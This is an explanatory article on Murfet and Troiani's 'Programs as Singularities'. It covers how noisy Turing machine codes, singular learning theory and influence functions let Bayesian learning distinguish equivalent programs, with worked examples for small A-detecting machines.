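# Programs as Singularities: Murfet and Troiani on computation and the geometry of learning

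## Background: programs, Bayesian learning and the question behind the paper

Two programs can compute the same function in different ways. To decide whether a string of As and Bs contains an A, one program might stop at the first A, while another counts every A in the string and compares the total with zero. In *Programs as Singularities*, Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani (2026) ask whether Bayesian learning can favour one of two such programs when it is given only strings and correct answers. They find that it can, in a setting built from small Turing machines. The preference there depends on the shape of the loss function around each program, which in turn depends on how errors in reading the program's code affect its output.

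The paper appeared in April 2025, and Murfet and Troiani revised it in September 2026. Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne when Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, announced its founding in October 2023 and credited Murfet with establishing its research agenda. Murfet later gave up tenure to direct research there. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, also from September 2026, Troiani and Murfet give their affiliation as Resolution and say they did most of the work on it at Timaeus. Resolution is a nonprofit that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute founded in 2026, with an emphasis on the theory of AI alignment.

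### Turing machines and their codes

A Turing machine works on a tape, a row of squares that each hold one symbol. A head sits over one square, and at every moment the machine is in one of finitely many states. A table of rules fixes what happens next, with one rule for each combination of symbol and state. Take this rule:

(A, reject) → (A, accept, Stay)

This rule applies when the head reads an A and the machine is in the state "reject". The machine then writes an A (leaving the square unchanged), enters the state "accept" and keeps the head where it is. A machine that looks for an A can use this rule to register that it has found one. The machine starts in "reject", another rule moves the head right past each B, and at the first A this rule switches the state to "accept".

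The whole table is the machine's code, written [M] for a machine M. With three symbols (A, B and a blank) and two states, the table has six rules, and each can prescribe any of 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 responses. That makes 18⁶, or about 34 million, possible codes.

A universal Turing machine runs any other Turing machine from its code. It keeps the code on a description tape as a list of five-part entries, and the rule above becomes (A, reject, A, accept, Stay). To simulate one step, it scans this tape for an entry whose first two parts match the current symbol and state, copies the other three parts to a working area and carries them out. Murfet and Troiani use a simplified version, limited to machines with one fixed set of symbols and states. It rereads the description tape for every simulated step, so running even a small program involves many reads of the same code, any of which could go wrong.

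### Learning a program from examples

Suppose someone has the strings and the correct answers but not the machine. Bayesian inference starts from a prior φ(w), which says how plausible each candidate w is before any data. The likelihood is the probability that w assigns to the observed answers. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that everything sums to one gives the posterior, the degree of belief after the data. For n independent examples,

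posterior(w) = φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)) / Zₙ

Here Zₙ is the rescaling constant and Lₙ(w) is the average, over the n examples, of the negative logarithm of the probability that w gives to the correct answer. The loss, L(w), is the average of Lₙ(w) over all possible datasets. As examples accumulate, small differences in loss produce large differences in likelihood. A candidate that gives every correct answer probability 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 and, after 100 examples, a likelihood of about 0.37. If the probability is 0.9 instead, the loss is about 0.105 and the likelihood after 100 examples is about 0.00003.

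This procedure cannot distinguish two programs that always agree if it only considers a list of codes. Their likelihoods are equal on every dataset, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities always equals the ratio of their prior probabilities. Murfet and Troiani therefore place the codes inside a continuous space of noisy codes, in which each entry is a probability distribution over possible values, and compare the posterior mass in a small neighbourhood of each program. This can distinguish programs with identical behaviour because their neighbours can behave quite differently.

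### Measuring the room around a program

Singular learning theory gives a way to measure the size of such a neighbourhood. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many parameters can give the same predictions. Let w* be a parameter that minimises the loss. The parameters near w* whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum form a set whose volume shrinks like ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors, as ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

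With one parameter w and an excess loss of w², the loss stays below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A lower λ means a flatter valley and a longer interval when ε is small. For ε = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 for w² and 0.2 for w⁴, and the ratio between them grows as ε shrinks.

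Murfet and Troiani define λ differently, but their definition gives the same values. They raise the excess loss to a power z and integrate it, weighted by the prior, to get a function of z. This function extends to the complex plane, except at poles on the negative real line, where it blows up. The largest pole is −λ. If the excess loss is w² on the interval from −1 to 1, with a constant weight of 1, the integral is 2/(2z + 1), which has its pole at z = −1/2, so λ is 1/2. For w⁴, the integral is 2/(4z + 1), which has its pole at z = −1/4, so λ is 1/4.

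With d parameters and an excess loss of w₁² + … + w_d², the volume scales as ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. This is the regular case of classical statistics, in which each parameter adds 1/2 to λ. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing, and one that enters through its fourth power adds 1/4, which is why Troiani and Murfet describe λ as an effective parameter count. The logarithmic factors appear when valleys cross. For example, an excess loss of w₁²w₂² vanishes along both axes, and the near-optimal area shrinks like ε^(1/2) times log(1/ε). Here λ is still 1/2, but a second number, the multiplicity m, rises from 1 to 2.

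Unlike the w² valley, the w⁴ valley is degenerate, because it has a direction along which the loss does not curve to second order. Murfet and Troiani use "singularity" for the local shape of the loss at any program's code, where the slope is zero, whether or not that shape is degenerate.

### How the posterior chooses between perfect programs

After n examples, an excess loss of ε multiplies a parameter's posterior weight by roughly exp(−nε). Parameters with an excess loss well under 1/n hardly suffer, and those far above it count for almost nothing. The posterior mass near w* is therefore about proportional to the volume at tolerance 1/n, which is n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm, and putting back the loss at w* itself, gives Watanabe's free energy formula:

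F = nL + λ log n + lower-order terms

The free energy F is the negative logarithm of the unnormalised posterior mass, so a low F means a large share of belief. L is the average loss at w* on the n examples. The next term is −(m − 1) log log n, and the remainder stays bounded in probability. The argument in the last paragraph is only a heuristic. Watanabe's theory rests on resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry that turns a complicated crossing of valleys into simple crossings. Clark reports in *Import AI 478* (2026) that AI agents at Resolution have written a computer-checked proof of that theorem in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

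For two programs that both answer every question correctly, the nL terms are equal on every dataset and cancel, leaving only the λ log n terms. The ratio of posterior masses therefore grows like n raised to the difference between the two learning coefficients. If one program sits in a w² valley and the other in a w⁴ valley, the ratio at n = 10,000 is 10,000^(1/4), a factor of 10 in favour of the w⁴ program (computing the two integrals exactly gives 10.2). The factor is about 3 at n = 100 and about 32 at n = 1,000,000.

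This preference grows slowly with the sample size n, while the penalty for extra loss grows exponentially. At n = 10,000, an extra loss of only 0.01 per example cuts a candidate's posterior mass by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. In the large-sample limit, geometry therefore affects only the choice among the most accurate programs.

Even there, the formula does not fully settle the choice. Murfet and Troiani expect some of the lower-order terms to play a significant role for programs in particular, and they call the learning coefficient "an appropriate starting point for the theory but not the complete story". In the toy example, for instance, a prior with ten times the density around the w² program would eliminate the other program's advantage at n = 10,000, although a larger sample would eventually restore it.

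With little data, the posterior can concentrate near a wrong program if that program has a low enough learning coefficient λ. In the talk *Algorithms as Phases*, Murfet (2023) calculates that, ignoring lower-order terms, the posterior shifts to the right program when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. If the wrong program has an extra loss of 0.01 per example and a λ lower by 1, n / log n must reach 100, which happens at about 650 examples. At 300 examples the posterior still concentrates near the wrong program, and at a few thousand it has moved to the right one. Murfet calls such a shift a phase transition in the posterior.

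### Why developmental interpretability wanted a result about programs

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, including Murfet (2023), set out a research programme centred on these shifts. Mechanistic interpretability usually looks for features and circuits inside a finished neural network. Developmental interpretability tries to understand the network's structure as it forms during training, one phase transition at a time. In the programme's most ambitious form, the record of transitions would reveal much of the underlying "program" of the trained network. Hoogland and colleagues compare this with the Curry-Howard correspondence in logic, under which a program can be identified with the transcript of its own construction.

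This matters for safety because evaluations test a model's behaviour on chosen inputs, and two models that pass the same tests may reach their answers in different ways internally. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper behind Timaeus's current agenda, raises a further concern about training. Most alignment techniques shape the training data, which affects behaviour only through the model's internal structure. The paper also points out that learning can favour a simpler, less accurate model over a more complex, accurate one.

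In early 2025 Timaeus described its agenda as linking patterns in the training data, the shape of the loss landscape, the path of the optimiser and the algorithms inside the trained model. It expected to prove precise versions of these links for a few tractable cases, including "certain smooth Turing machines". In the best case, it hoped to read control flow, recursion, variable binding and error correction directly from the geometry of the loss. *Programs as Singularities* followed within months and addresses two of these, control flow and error correction.

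Researchers in this programme study Turing machines because claims about their internal mechanisms can be checked. If a researcher measures the loss around a neural network and takes the result as a sign of some internal mechanism, nobody has the network's table of rules to compare it with. A Turing machine with six rules, by contrast, can be traced by hand, read by read. Murfet argued in the 2023 talk that a theory that works where researchers already understand what "structure" means might give hints for learning machines, where they do not. Even for programs, though, Murfet and Troiani concede that no general formal definition of internal structure exists, so their evidence has to come from examples.

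Applying results about programs to neural networks remains a separate problem. The free energy formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas developers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes seen in training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense, reasoning that the same loss landscape governs both processes. Vanessa Kosoy reviewed their post on LessWrong and rated the agenda among the most interesting in the field, but she named two missing pieces, neither of which a theorem about Turing machines supplies. They are the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and an account of what makes neural network architectures special among singular models.

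### The work before 2025

The mathematics came out of logic, where Thomas Ehrhard and Laurent Regnier introduced a way to differentiate a program with respect to an input in 2003. A program may use many copies of the same input, and the derivative sums the results of replacing exactly one copy with something else. James Clift brought Turing machines into this framework in a 2017 master's thesis at Melbourne. *Derivatives of Turing Machines in Linear Logic* (Clift and Murfet, 2018) used the framework to extend a universal machine's run from exact codes to uncertain ones, and treated recovering an unknown machine from its outputs as an inference problem.

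Clift, Murfet and James Wallbridge brought singular learning theory into this line of work with *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021), which assigned a singularity to each pairing of a program with a learning problem. Thomas Waring's 2021 master's thesis, also at Melbourne, treated a more general class of such problems. Hoogland and colleagues cited both as preliminary work for their research programme.

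In the 2023 talk, Murfet laid out the whole intended chain, from the structure of learning to singularities, then to equations among the derivatives of the loss, and finally to the structure of algorithms. In the slides, he listed kinds of structure that should appear in the geometry, such as symmetry, factorisation and modularity, but acknowledged that "we lack examples". The post *Simple versus Short* worked out an example using Turing machines with errors, in which the learning coefficient depends on more than the number of effective parameters. The 2025 paper added more examples and a common way to describe them, the error syndrome, which is a record of which reads of the code went wrong, and how, during one run of a program.

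## How a Turing machine becomes a point on a loss landscape

The construction starts with a Turing machine's table of rules, makes the entries uncertain, and measures how much of that uncertainty carries through to the output. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) motivates the uncertainty with physics. No real memory holds a perfect logical state, because each stored symbol corresponds to many microscopic states and the hardware constantly fluctuates among them. Murfet and Troiani similarly hold that running a code always carries some small chance of a read error, though the explanations they ultimately care about are ordinary codes.

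### Noisy codes

In the rule (A, reject) → (A, accept, Stay), the left side stays fixed, and each of the three entries on the right becomes a probability distribution. For example, "accept" might become "accept with probability 0.99, reject with probability 0.01".

A distribution over k options takes k − 1 numbers to specify, since the last probability follows from the others. With |Σ| symbols, |Q| states and three directions, one rule needs (|Σ| − 1) + (|Q| − 1) + 2 = |Σ| + |Q| numbers. The table has |Σ||Q| rules, so the space W of noisy codes has dimension

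d = |Σ||Q|(|Σ| + |Q|)

For three symbols and two states, d is 6 × 5 = 30. The roughly 34 million ordinary codes are the corners of W, where every distribution puts all its probability on one value.

Near the code [M] of a machine, Murfet and Troiani use coordinates w₁, …, w_d, each giving the probability of a specific misreading, such as reading "reject" where the rule above has "accept". The coordinates are all zero at [M], and none can be negative inside W.

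### Running a noisy code

The universal machine has four tapes: the description tape, a tape for the simulated machine's state, a working tape that serves as the simulated machine's own tape, and a staging tape for instructions copied from a matching rule. To simulate one step, it scans the whole description tape from left to right, and only then carries out the copied instructions. With N rules, this cycle takes the universal machine 10N + 5 steps, or 65 for six rules.

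When the code is noisy, the machine draws an independent sample every time it uses an entry, including when it recomputes earlier steps. Suppose the first simulated step has changed the state to "accept". In the second step, the universal machine compares the current state with the state in each of the six rules. Each comparison uses its own copy of the current state, which the model produces by replaying the first step with new samples. If one replay produces "reject" instead of "accept", that comparison uses "reject" while the other five use "accept". A single scan can then match two rules, in which case the later one overwrites the earlier one on the staging tape, or match none, in which case the old state carries over.

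Murfet and Troiani call a route from an entry in the code to the final state a "computation path". In a run of two simulated steps, a symbol entry has N paths, one for each comparison in the second step. A direction entry also has N, because the direction determines which symbol the head reads next. A state entry has N + 2: one for each comparison, one for its direct use in the second step, and one for the case where no rule matches. With six rules (N = 6), each rule has 20 paths and the whole code has 120.

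After a fixed number t of simulated steps, the model assigns each possible final state a probability that is a polynomial in the coordinates of W. At a corner, it assigns probability 1 to the state that the ordinary machine would reach.

A simpler model would draw one complete code at the start and run it without further errors. Clift and Murfet (2018), in *Derivatives of Turing machines in Linear Logic*, rejected this standard treatment of uncertainty because it depends only on the function that an algorithm computes. For a universal machine, it would show whether permanently changing an entry makes the answer wrong, but not how often or when a run uses the entry, which resampling captures.

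It also makes the model less realistic. When a physical computer misreads its state, it continues with that one wrong state and does not use different states for different comparisons. The argument from fluctuating hardware therefore justifies including errors in reading the code, but not replaying the past. Clift and Murfet instead interpret the probabilities as the beliefs of a "naive Bayesian" observer, who keeps a separate probability distribution for each tape square and for the state. The observer treats the squares and the state as independent even though they are not. Murfet and Troiani call their model of noisy execution unusual.

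### From the loss to the polynomial H

Let p(x, w) be the probability that the noisy code w ends in a wrong state on input x, and let q(x) be the probability of that input. Murfet and Troiani define

H(w) = Σₓ q(x) p(x, w)²

H is the average squared probability of a wrong output. It is zero at every code that gives the correct output for every input. Because H is a polynomial, its derivatives are easier to calculate than those of the loss, which contains logarithms.

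H can stand in for the loss only if the two grow at the same rate near a correct program, and without an adjustment they do not. If the right answer has probability 1, the excess loss on an input is −log(1 − p), which is about p for small p, while H contains p². Murfet and Troiani solve this by moving all the probabilities, both the true ones and the model's, a small fraction μ of the way towards 50:50. The excess loss then grows like p² near p = 0. With μ = 0.01, the right answer has a true probability of 0.995, and the excess loss is roughly 100 times H very close to the program.

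Murfet and Troiani prove that, for any fixed μ, the ratio of the excess loss to H stays between two positive constants near a correct program. Constant factors do not affect the exponent λ, the local learning coefficient, so H and the loss have the same λ. H and the loss also have the same flat directions to second order. Smoothing does change λ, since going from p to p² halves it, but this happens for every correct program, which preserves their order by λ.

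### Error syndromes and influence functions

The term "error syndrome" comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. Here, a syndrome assigns to each computation path either "no error" or a particular wrong value. Its weight is the number of errors of each kind. In a two-step run with six rules, three symbols and two states, 192 syndromes contain exactly one misreading.

The influence function gᵢ(x) is the number of single misreadings of kind i that make the output wrong on input x. If a state entry has eight paths, and a misreading on any one of three of them would spoil the answer on x, then gᵢ(x) = 3. Each of these misreadings happens with probability of about wᵢ when the wᵢ are small, and two misreadings in the same run are much rarer. To first order, therefore,

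p(x, w) ≈ g₁(x)w₁ + … + g_d(x)w_d

Squaring this and averaging over the inputs gives

H(w) ≈ Σᵢⱼ E[gᵢgⱼ] wᵢwⱼ

where E is the average over inputs. This has no linear term, so the slope at the program is zero. Differentiating twice gives the entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2E[gᵢgⱼ]

An entry is large if the two kinds of misreading tend to cause errors on the same inputs, and zero if there is no input on which both can cause errors.

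Moving a small distance s from the program in a direction v = (v₁, …, v_d) raises H by about s² E[(v₁g₁ + … + v_d g_d)²]. This second-order term is zero only if v₁g₁ + … + v_d g_d is zero on every input. The Hessian is therefore invertible exactly when the influence functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Murfet and Troiani summarise this condition as "different parts of the code have different effects".

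If a misreading never matters on its own, its influence function is zero and its direction is flat to second order. Two misreadings with the same effect also make the Hessian degenerate, but this does not give the posterior more room. If g₁ = g₂, the leading term of H is a multiple of (w₁ + w₂)², which is flat along the line w₁ = −w₂. This line leaves W immediately, because one of the two probabilities would have to be negative. Inside W, the points where (w₁ + w₂)² is below ε form a triangle of area ε/2, so λ is 1, the same as for w₁² + w₂².

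The paper's general theorem extends the formula to derivatives of every order. Let Aˢ(x) be the number of syndromes of weight s that make the output wrong on x. Murfet and Troiani prove that each derivative of H at [M] is a linear combination of the averages E[AˢAᵗ], with coefficients that do not depend on M. Second derivatives involve only single misreadings, while higher derivatives can also involve combinations of misreadings. Because H is a polynomial, its derivatives at [M] determine it, so these averages determine the whole shape of H around the program.

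### A toy case: two reads or three

An invented example, much simpler than a universal machine, shows how this affects λ. Suppose a program depends on one bit of code and misreads it with probability w each time it reads it, independently of the other reads.

The first version reads the bit twice and succeeds only if both reads are correct. It fails with probability 1 − (1 − w)² = 2w − w², so the leading term of H is 4w² and λ = 1/2. Either misreading on its own makes the answer wrong, so the influence function is 2. The formula gives a second derivative of 2 × 2² = 8, which matches 4w².

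The second version reads the bit three times and takes a majority vote. It fails only if at least two reads are wrong, which has probability 3w²(1 − w) + w³ = 3w² − 2w³. The leading term of H is now 9w⁴, so λ = 1/4. No single misreading changes the output, so the influence function is zero and so is the second derivative of H. Three different pairs of misreadings do change the output, and the coefficient 9 is the square of that number.

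At w = 0.01 the first version fails about 2% of the time and the second about 0.03%. H stays below 0.0001 up to w = 0.005 for the first version and up to about w = 0.059 for the second, nearly 12 times as far.

This difference depends on the machine resampling the bit at each read. If it drew the bit once and reused it, every read would return the same value, both versions would fail with probability w, and λ would be 1/2 for both.

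### What linear logic contributes

Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. A proof must use each ordinary assumption exactly once, and can copy or discard only assumptions marked with an exclamation point. Proofs in this logic also act as algorithms. Murfet and Troiani encode a run of the universal machine as a proof that uses a fixed number of copies of each code entry. In a talk abstract on the Centre of Australian Category Theory's website, Troiani says this work extends Girard's encoding of Turing machines.

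The copies correspond to the computation paths. When Murfet and Troiani interpret the proof in vector spaces and replace a definite entry with a distribution, the rule of taking a new sample at every use follows.

The derivative that Ehrhard and Regnier introduced also works on copies. If an algorithm π uses an input a three times, its derivative in the direction of another input b is

π(b, a, a) + π(a, b, a) + π(a, a, b)

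If a is the correct entry and b a wrong one, each term is the output after a single misreading. Subtracting the correct output π(a, a, a) from each term gives the rate at which the output probabilities change as b begins to replace a. Clift and Murfet proved this link between the logical derivative and the ordinary derivative of the resampled probabilities. An influence function counts the terms whose output is wrong.

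Murfet and Troiani say that one could derive the same geometry without the logic, by listing the computation paths directly and defining noisy execution from them. They consider that version easier but shallower, because it doesn't explain where the paths come from. The logic also gives them a reason to prefer their noise model. Many other ways of smoothing a universal machine would link λ to program length, since unused entries often create flat directions. In general, though, they expect no deeper relation between the geometry of those models and how the program runs.

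### How much depends on the choice of machine

The main objection to the construction is that the geometry depends on the universal machine, its encoding and the noise model, as well as on the program. In an extreme example from Murfet and Troiani, a universal machine has extra subroutines that recognise part of a program and look up its result in a built-in table instead of computing it. The geometry then does not reflect any structure inside that part.

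Even the order of the rules on the description tape can change an influence function, because when inconsistent copies of the current symbol or state make two rules match, the later rule overrides the earlier one.

Murfet and Troiani reply that internal structure belongs to the process of executing the table of rules, not to the table alone, so a different way of executing it can have a different structure. They claim to have built one structure-preserving map from Turing machines to singularities, but not that it is unique.

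This reply is coherent, but it leaves the geometry without an important guarantee that Kolmogorov complexity has. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and it also depends on the universal machine. But switching machines changes it by at most a constant that is the same for all strings, because each machine can simulate the other with a program of fixed length. Murfet and Troiani say that no present theory makes a similar claim about the geometry, and that it is unclear what such a claim could be.

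The posterior puts more weight on whichever of two perfect programs has the lower learning coefficient, so a bound of the same kind would not be enough here. If changing the machine shifted one coefficient by even a small constant, it could reverse their order, and the odds in favour of the other program would then grow without limit as data accumulated. A useful theorem would have to show that the order of the coefficients is preserved, and exclude machines like the one with the look-up table.

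The rough link between the learning coefficient and program length probably holds for many models, given two earlier results. Clift and colleagues proved that the learning coefficient for a learning problem has an upper bound, which rises with the number of rules in the smallest machine that solves the problem. Clift and Murfet found that two different encodings of a Turing machine's step in linear logic lead to the same resampled probabilities. The finer link with internal structure, the new claim in *Programs as Singularities*, holds only relative to a stated way of running the code.

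Clift and colleagues thought the dependence on the machine could be useful. They suggested adding subroutines to the universal machine to change the learning coefficients, so that a search for a program would be less likely to get stuck near a wrong answer with a low coefficient.

Murfet and Troiani also fix the number of simulated steps, t, which they acknowledge is a limitation. If two programs halt on every input, some number of steps is enough to compare their normal runs. But a run with errors may never halt, so the geometry can keep changing as t grows. Murfet and Troiani would like a proof that programs with this problem lose posterior mass exponentially fast, which would justify a fixed cutoff.

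The set of inputs is also finite. Murfet and Troiani point out that a machine can inspect only a limited stretch of tape in a fixed number of steps, so only finitely many input patterns can affect the result. But a small set of inputs creates flat directions whatever the program. Each influence function is a list with one number per input, so the Hessian's rank cannot exceed the number of inputs. With 30 parameters and six test strings, at least 24 independent directions are flat to second order.

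## What the geometry reveals in worked examples

Murfet and Troiani count all the harmful misreadings for detectA⁽⁰⁾, the small machine that looks for an A. They run it for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, each with probability 1/6. The machine starts in "reject" on the first symbol of the string.

### A program with 30 possible errors

The machine's six rules allow 30 kinds of misreading. In the table, each number labels an error, and the word after it is the value the machine reads by mistake.

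| Rule | Symbol errors | State error | Direction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (blank, reject) → (blank, reject, Stay) | 1 A, 2 B | 3 accept | 4 Left, 5 Right |
| (blank, accept) → (blank, accept, Stay) | 6 A, 7 B | 8 reject | 9 Left, 10 Right |
| (A, reject) → (A, accept, Stay) | 11 blank, 12 B | 13 reject | 14 Left, 15 Right |
| (A, accept) → (A, accept, Stay) | 16 blank, 17 B | 18 reject | 19 Left, 20 Right |
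| (B, reject) → (B, reject, Right) | 21 blank, 22 A | 23 accept | 24 Stay, 25 Left |
| (B, accept) → (B, accept, Stay) | 26 blank, 27 A | 28 reject | 29 Left, 30 Right |

Most of these errors are harmless on their own. The symbol the machine writes in its second step and the direction it then moves come too late to affect the final state. The first step uses only the rule for (A, reject) or (B, reject), so symbol and direction errors in the other four rules never matter. Error 8 is harmless because the machine does not move after accepting, so it never reads a blank while in the state "accept" unless there is another error.

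Only six errors can make the output wrong by themselves. Their influence functions, which count the harmful single misreadings on each string, are:

| Error | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 23 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

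The 2 for error 24 on BA comes from the way the universal machine scans the rules. After the first step, the head should be over the A. If the machine misreads "Right" as "Stay" for one comparison, it uses the B instead for that comparison. If the error occurs in the comparison with (A, reject), no rule matches and the old state, "reject", carries over. If it occurs in the comparison with (B, reject), that rule matches too, and its "reject" overwrites the correct "accept" because it comes later on the description tape. An error in any of the other four comparisons doesn't affect the result.

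In error 25, a comparison receives a blank instead of a B. The rule (blank, reject) can then match wrongly, but (A, reject) comes later and corrects the result, so the count is only 1. The count would be 2 if the blank rules came last on the tape. This difference between errors 24 and 25 comes from the order of the rules, not from how the program finds an A.

### Four curved directions

For small error probabilities, the table gives the chance of a wrong answer on each string. It is about w₁₈ on A, AB and AA, w₃ + w₂₃ on B, w₁₃ + w₂₃ + 2w₂₄ + w₂₅ on BA, and 2w₂₃ on BB. Squaring and averaging gives

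H ≈ (1/6)[3w₁₈² + (w₃ + w₂₃)² + (w₁₃ + w₂₃ + 2w₂₄ + w₂₅)² + 4w₂₃²]

None of the four squared terms depends on the others, so the Hessian has rank 4. The other 26 directions are flat to second order. In unit-length coordinates along the eigenvectors of the Hessian,

H ≈ 0.50u₁² + 0.13u₂² + 0.62u₃² + 1.42u₄²

Murfet and Troiani print coefficients twice as large, which corresponds to dividing each coordinate by √2.

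The direction u₁ is error 18 alone, because that error shares no input with the other five. If a string starts with A, the first step switches the machine to "accept", and the second step applies the rule (A, accept). Error 18 misreads that rule's state as "reject", which spoils the answer on half of the inputs. The steepest direction is u₄, which mainly mixes errors 23 and 24, both in the rule (B, reject). Murfet and Troiani point out that one would expect strong curvature along u₁, because the two-step program relies so heavily on the entry that error 18 affects.

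Of the 26 flat directions, 24 are the errors that are harmless alone. The other two combine changes to two weights. One raises w₂₄ and lowers w₁₃ by twice as much, and the other raises w₂₅ and lowers w₁₃ by the same amount. Both leave w₁₃ + 2w₂₄ + w₂₅ unchanged. Murfet and Troiani interpret them as a non-obvious trade-off between two rules. But both would require a negative w₁₃, so they point outside W and the posterior cannot spread along them.

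### From curvature to a learning coefficient

Murfet and Troiani do not give the learning coefficient λ of detectA⁽⁰⁾ on the full space, but the program's rules are simple enough to work it out. Probabilities in W are never negative, so errors cannot cancel. If H is below ε, each of the six influential errors is therefore at most of order √ε. The region where H is below ε then has volume at most of order ε³, so λ is at least 3.

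The other 24 errors affect the output only in combination. If each has a probability of order ε^(1/4), any two occur together with a probability of order √ε, and H stays of order ε. This region has a volume of order ε³ × ε⁶ = ε⁹, so λ is at most 9. The second-order analysis therefore places λ between 3 and 9, compared with 15 for a regular model with 30 parameters.

Following what the program does gives a lower upper bound. Suppose the universal machine reads all six states correctly, as well as the direction in (B, reject). If the string starts with A, the machine enters "accept" and no rule takes it out again. If the string starts with B, the machine stays in "reject" and the head moves to the next square, where the correct rule applies. The answer is right whatever values the other 22 errors take, so only eight (3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 24, 25 and 28) need to be of order √ε, which lowers the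 upper bound to 4.

The lower bound is also 4. Murfet and Troiani note that errors 12 and 28 together can make the answer wrong on A, and so can errors 8, 11 and 14 together. If H is below ε, the products w₁₂w₂₈ and w₈w₁₁w₁₄ must therefore both be at most of order √ε. Each condition reduces the volume by another factor of √ε, up to logarithms, which adds 1/2 to the earlier lower bound of 3.

In this two-step setting, λ = 4. Errors 8 and 28 together contribute the last unit, although the Hessian is zero in both directions. These errors would let the machine leave "accept" on a blank or a B, which happens only if another error has already occurred.

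### The revised claim about error correction

A program that tolerates errors should have a wider valley around it, and the April 2025 version of *Programs as Singularities* stated a general bound of this kind. If a machine gives the right output on every input despite any C misreadings, the bound said, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

where d is the dimension of W. The reasoning is similar to the argument for 9 above. A wrong output takes at least C + 1 errors, so every error can be as large as ε^(1/(2(C+1))) while H stays of order ε. Correcting any single error would halve the general upper limit of d/2.

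No machine with more than one state can meet the condition for C = 1 if every error is possible, because the last simulated step reads the final state from the code and no later step can repair a mistake in that state. Errors 3, 13, 18 and 23 all damage detectA⁽⁰⁾ in this way. The April bound was therefore only vacuously true, since it applied to no such machine.

In the September 2026 revision, Murfet and Troiani first choose a set of allowed errors and fix the probability of every other error at zero. The bound keeps its form, but d becomes the number of allowed errors and λ becomes the learning coefficient of the restricted model. For detectA⁽⁰⁾ they allow the 24 errors that are harmless alone. The machine corrects any single one of these, so the bound is 24/4 = 6. The bound is loose because the true coefficient of the restricted model is 1, since only errors 8 and 28 need to be small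 within this set.

The first version appeared to imply that error correction lowers a program's learning coefficient, and hence that the posterior favours it. The second does not support that conclusion, because it does not cover the full space, where the posterior compares programs. Murfet and Troiani add that a correction mechanism may need extra rules, which introduce their own errors, so whether it lowers the learning coefficient depends on the noise model. Majority voting can help if the voting mechanism is protected, as it was in the toy program that reads a bit three times, where the vote never failed.

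### Two machines for the same task

According to the abstract of *Programs as Singularities*, two algorithms that compute the same function can have different geometry. The paper includes a second machine for the same task, detectA⁽¹⁾, which came out of the sampling experiments of Clift and colleagues in 2021:

| Rule | Response |
|---|---|
| (blank, reject) | (B, reject, Right) |
| (blank, accept) | (blank, accept, Left) |
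| (A, reject) | (blank, accept, Left) |
| (A, accept) | (blank, accept, Left) |
| (B, reject) | (blank, reject, Right) |
| (B, accept) | (blank, accept, Left) |

This machine erases the string as it reads, and after finding an A it moves left forever. Murfet and Troiani compare the two machines in only one direction, error 13, and the comparison shows no difference between these equivalent programs. Both have an influence of 1 on BA and 0 on the other strings, so the leading term of H is w²/6 and λ is 1/2 along that line.

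The paper does not repeat the full count for detectA⁽¹⁾, but doing so reveals a small difference. On a string that starts with A, this machine steps left onto a blank, so its second step uses (blank, accept) instead of (A, accept). Error 8 now has the influence function that error 18 previously had. Error 24 now has an influence of 1 on BA, because a machine that erases a B and stays in place reads a blank next. The rest of the influence table is the same. The Hessian again has rank 4, but some of its entries differ.

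The learning coefficient is 4 for both machines. Each stays correct if the same eight entries are protected, which gives the upper bound, and similar combinations of errors give the lower bound. The machines differ in the multiplicity m, which governs the logarithmic factor in the volume. The second machine has another way to stay correct. If it reads the direction in (A, reject) correctly, its second step always finds a blank, and errors in the states in (A, accept) and (B, accept) do no harm. Keeping that direction correct means keeping two errors small, the same number as for the two states. Two valleys of equal dimension therefore cross at the program, so m is 2.

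The first machine stays on the square it has just written. To get the same protection, it must read both the written symbol and the direction correctly, which means keeping four errors small. This valley has fewer dimensions than the main one, and m is 1. The ratio of posterior masses therefore grows in proportion to log n, in favour of the machine that walks left. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples multiplies this ratio by only about 1.5.

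The abstract's claim therefore holds for this pair, at least for two steps and six strings, but the learning coefficient is the same for both. *Patterning* (2026), a paper on neural networks, describes the local learning coefficient as determining which algorithm the posterior favours among those with equal loss. Here, that preference depends instead on the next term in the free energy.

The 2021 experiments do not show whether equivalent programs can differ in λ, because Clift and colleagues estimated only one coefficient for each learning problem. In theory, that coefficient is the lowest value of λ over all the problem's solutions. To estimate it, they sampled from the posterior at several temperatures and took the slope of the average loss against temperature.

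| | detectA | parityCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Does the string contain an A? | Are there as many As as Bs? |
| Parameters | 30 | 240 |
| Examples per dataset | 200 | 100 |
| Datasets | 4 | 3 |
| Simulated steps | 10 | 42 |
| Estimated λ | 3.2 to 8.1 | 3.9 to 4.4 |
| λ if regular | 15 | 120 |

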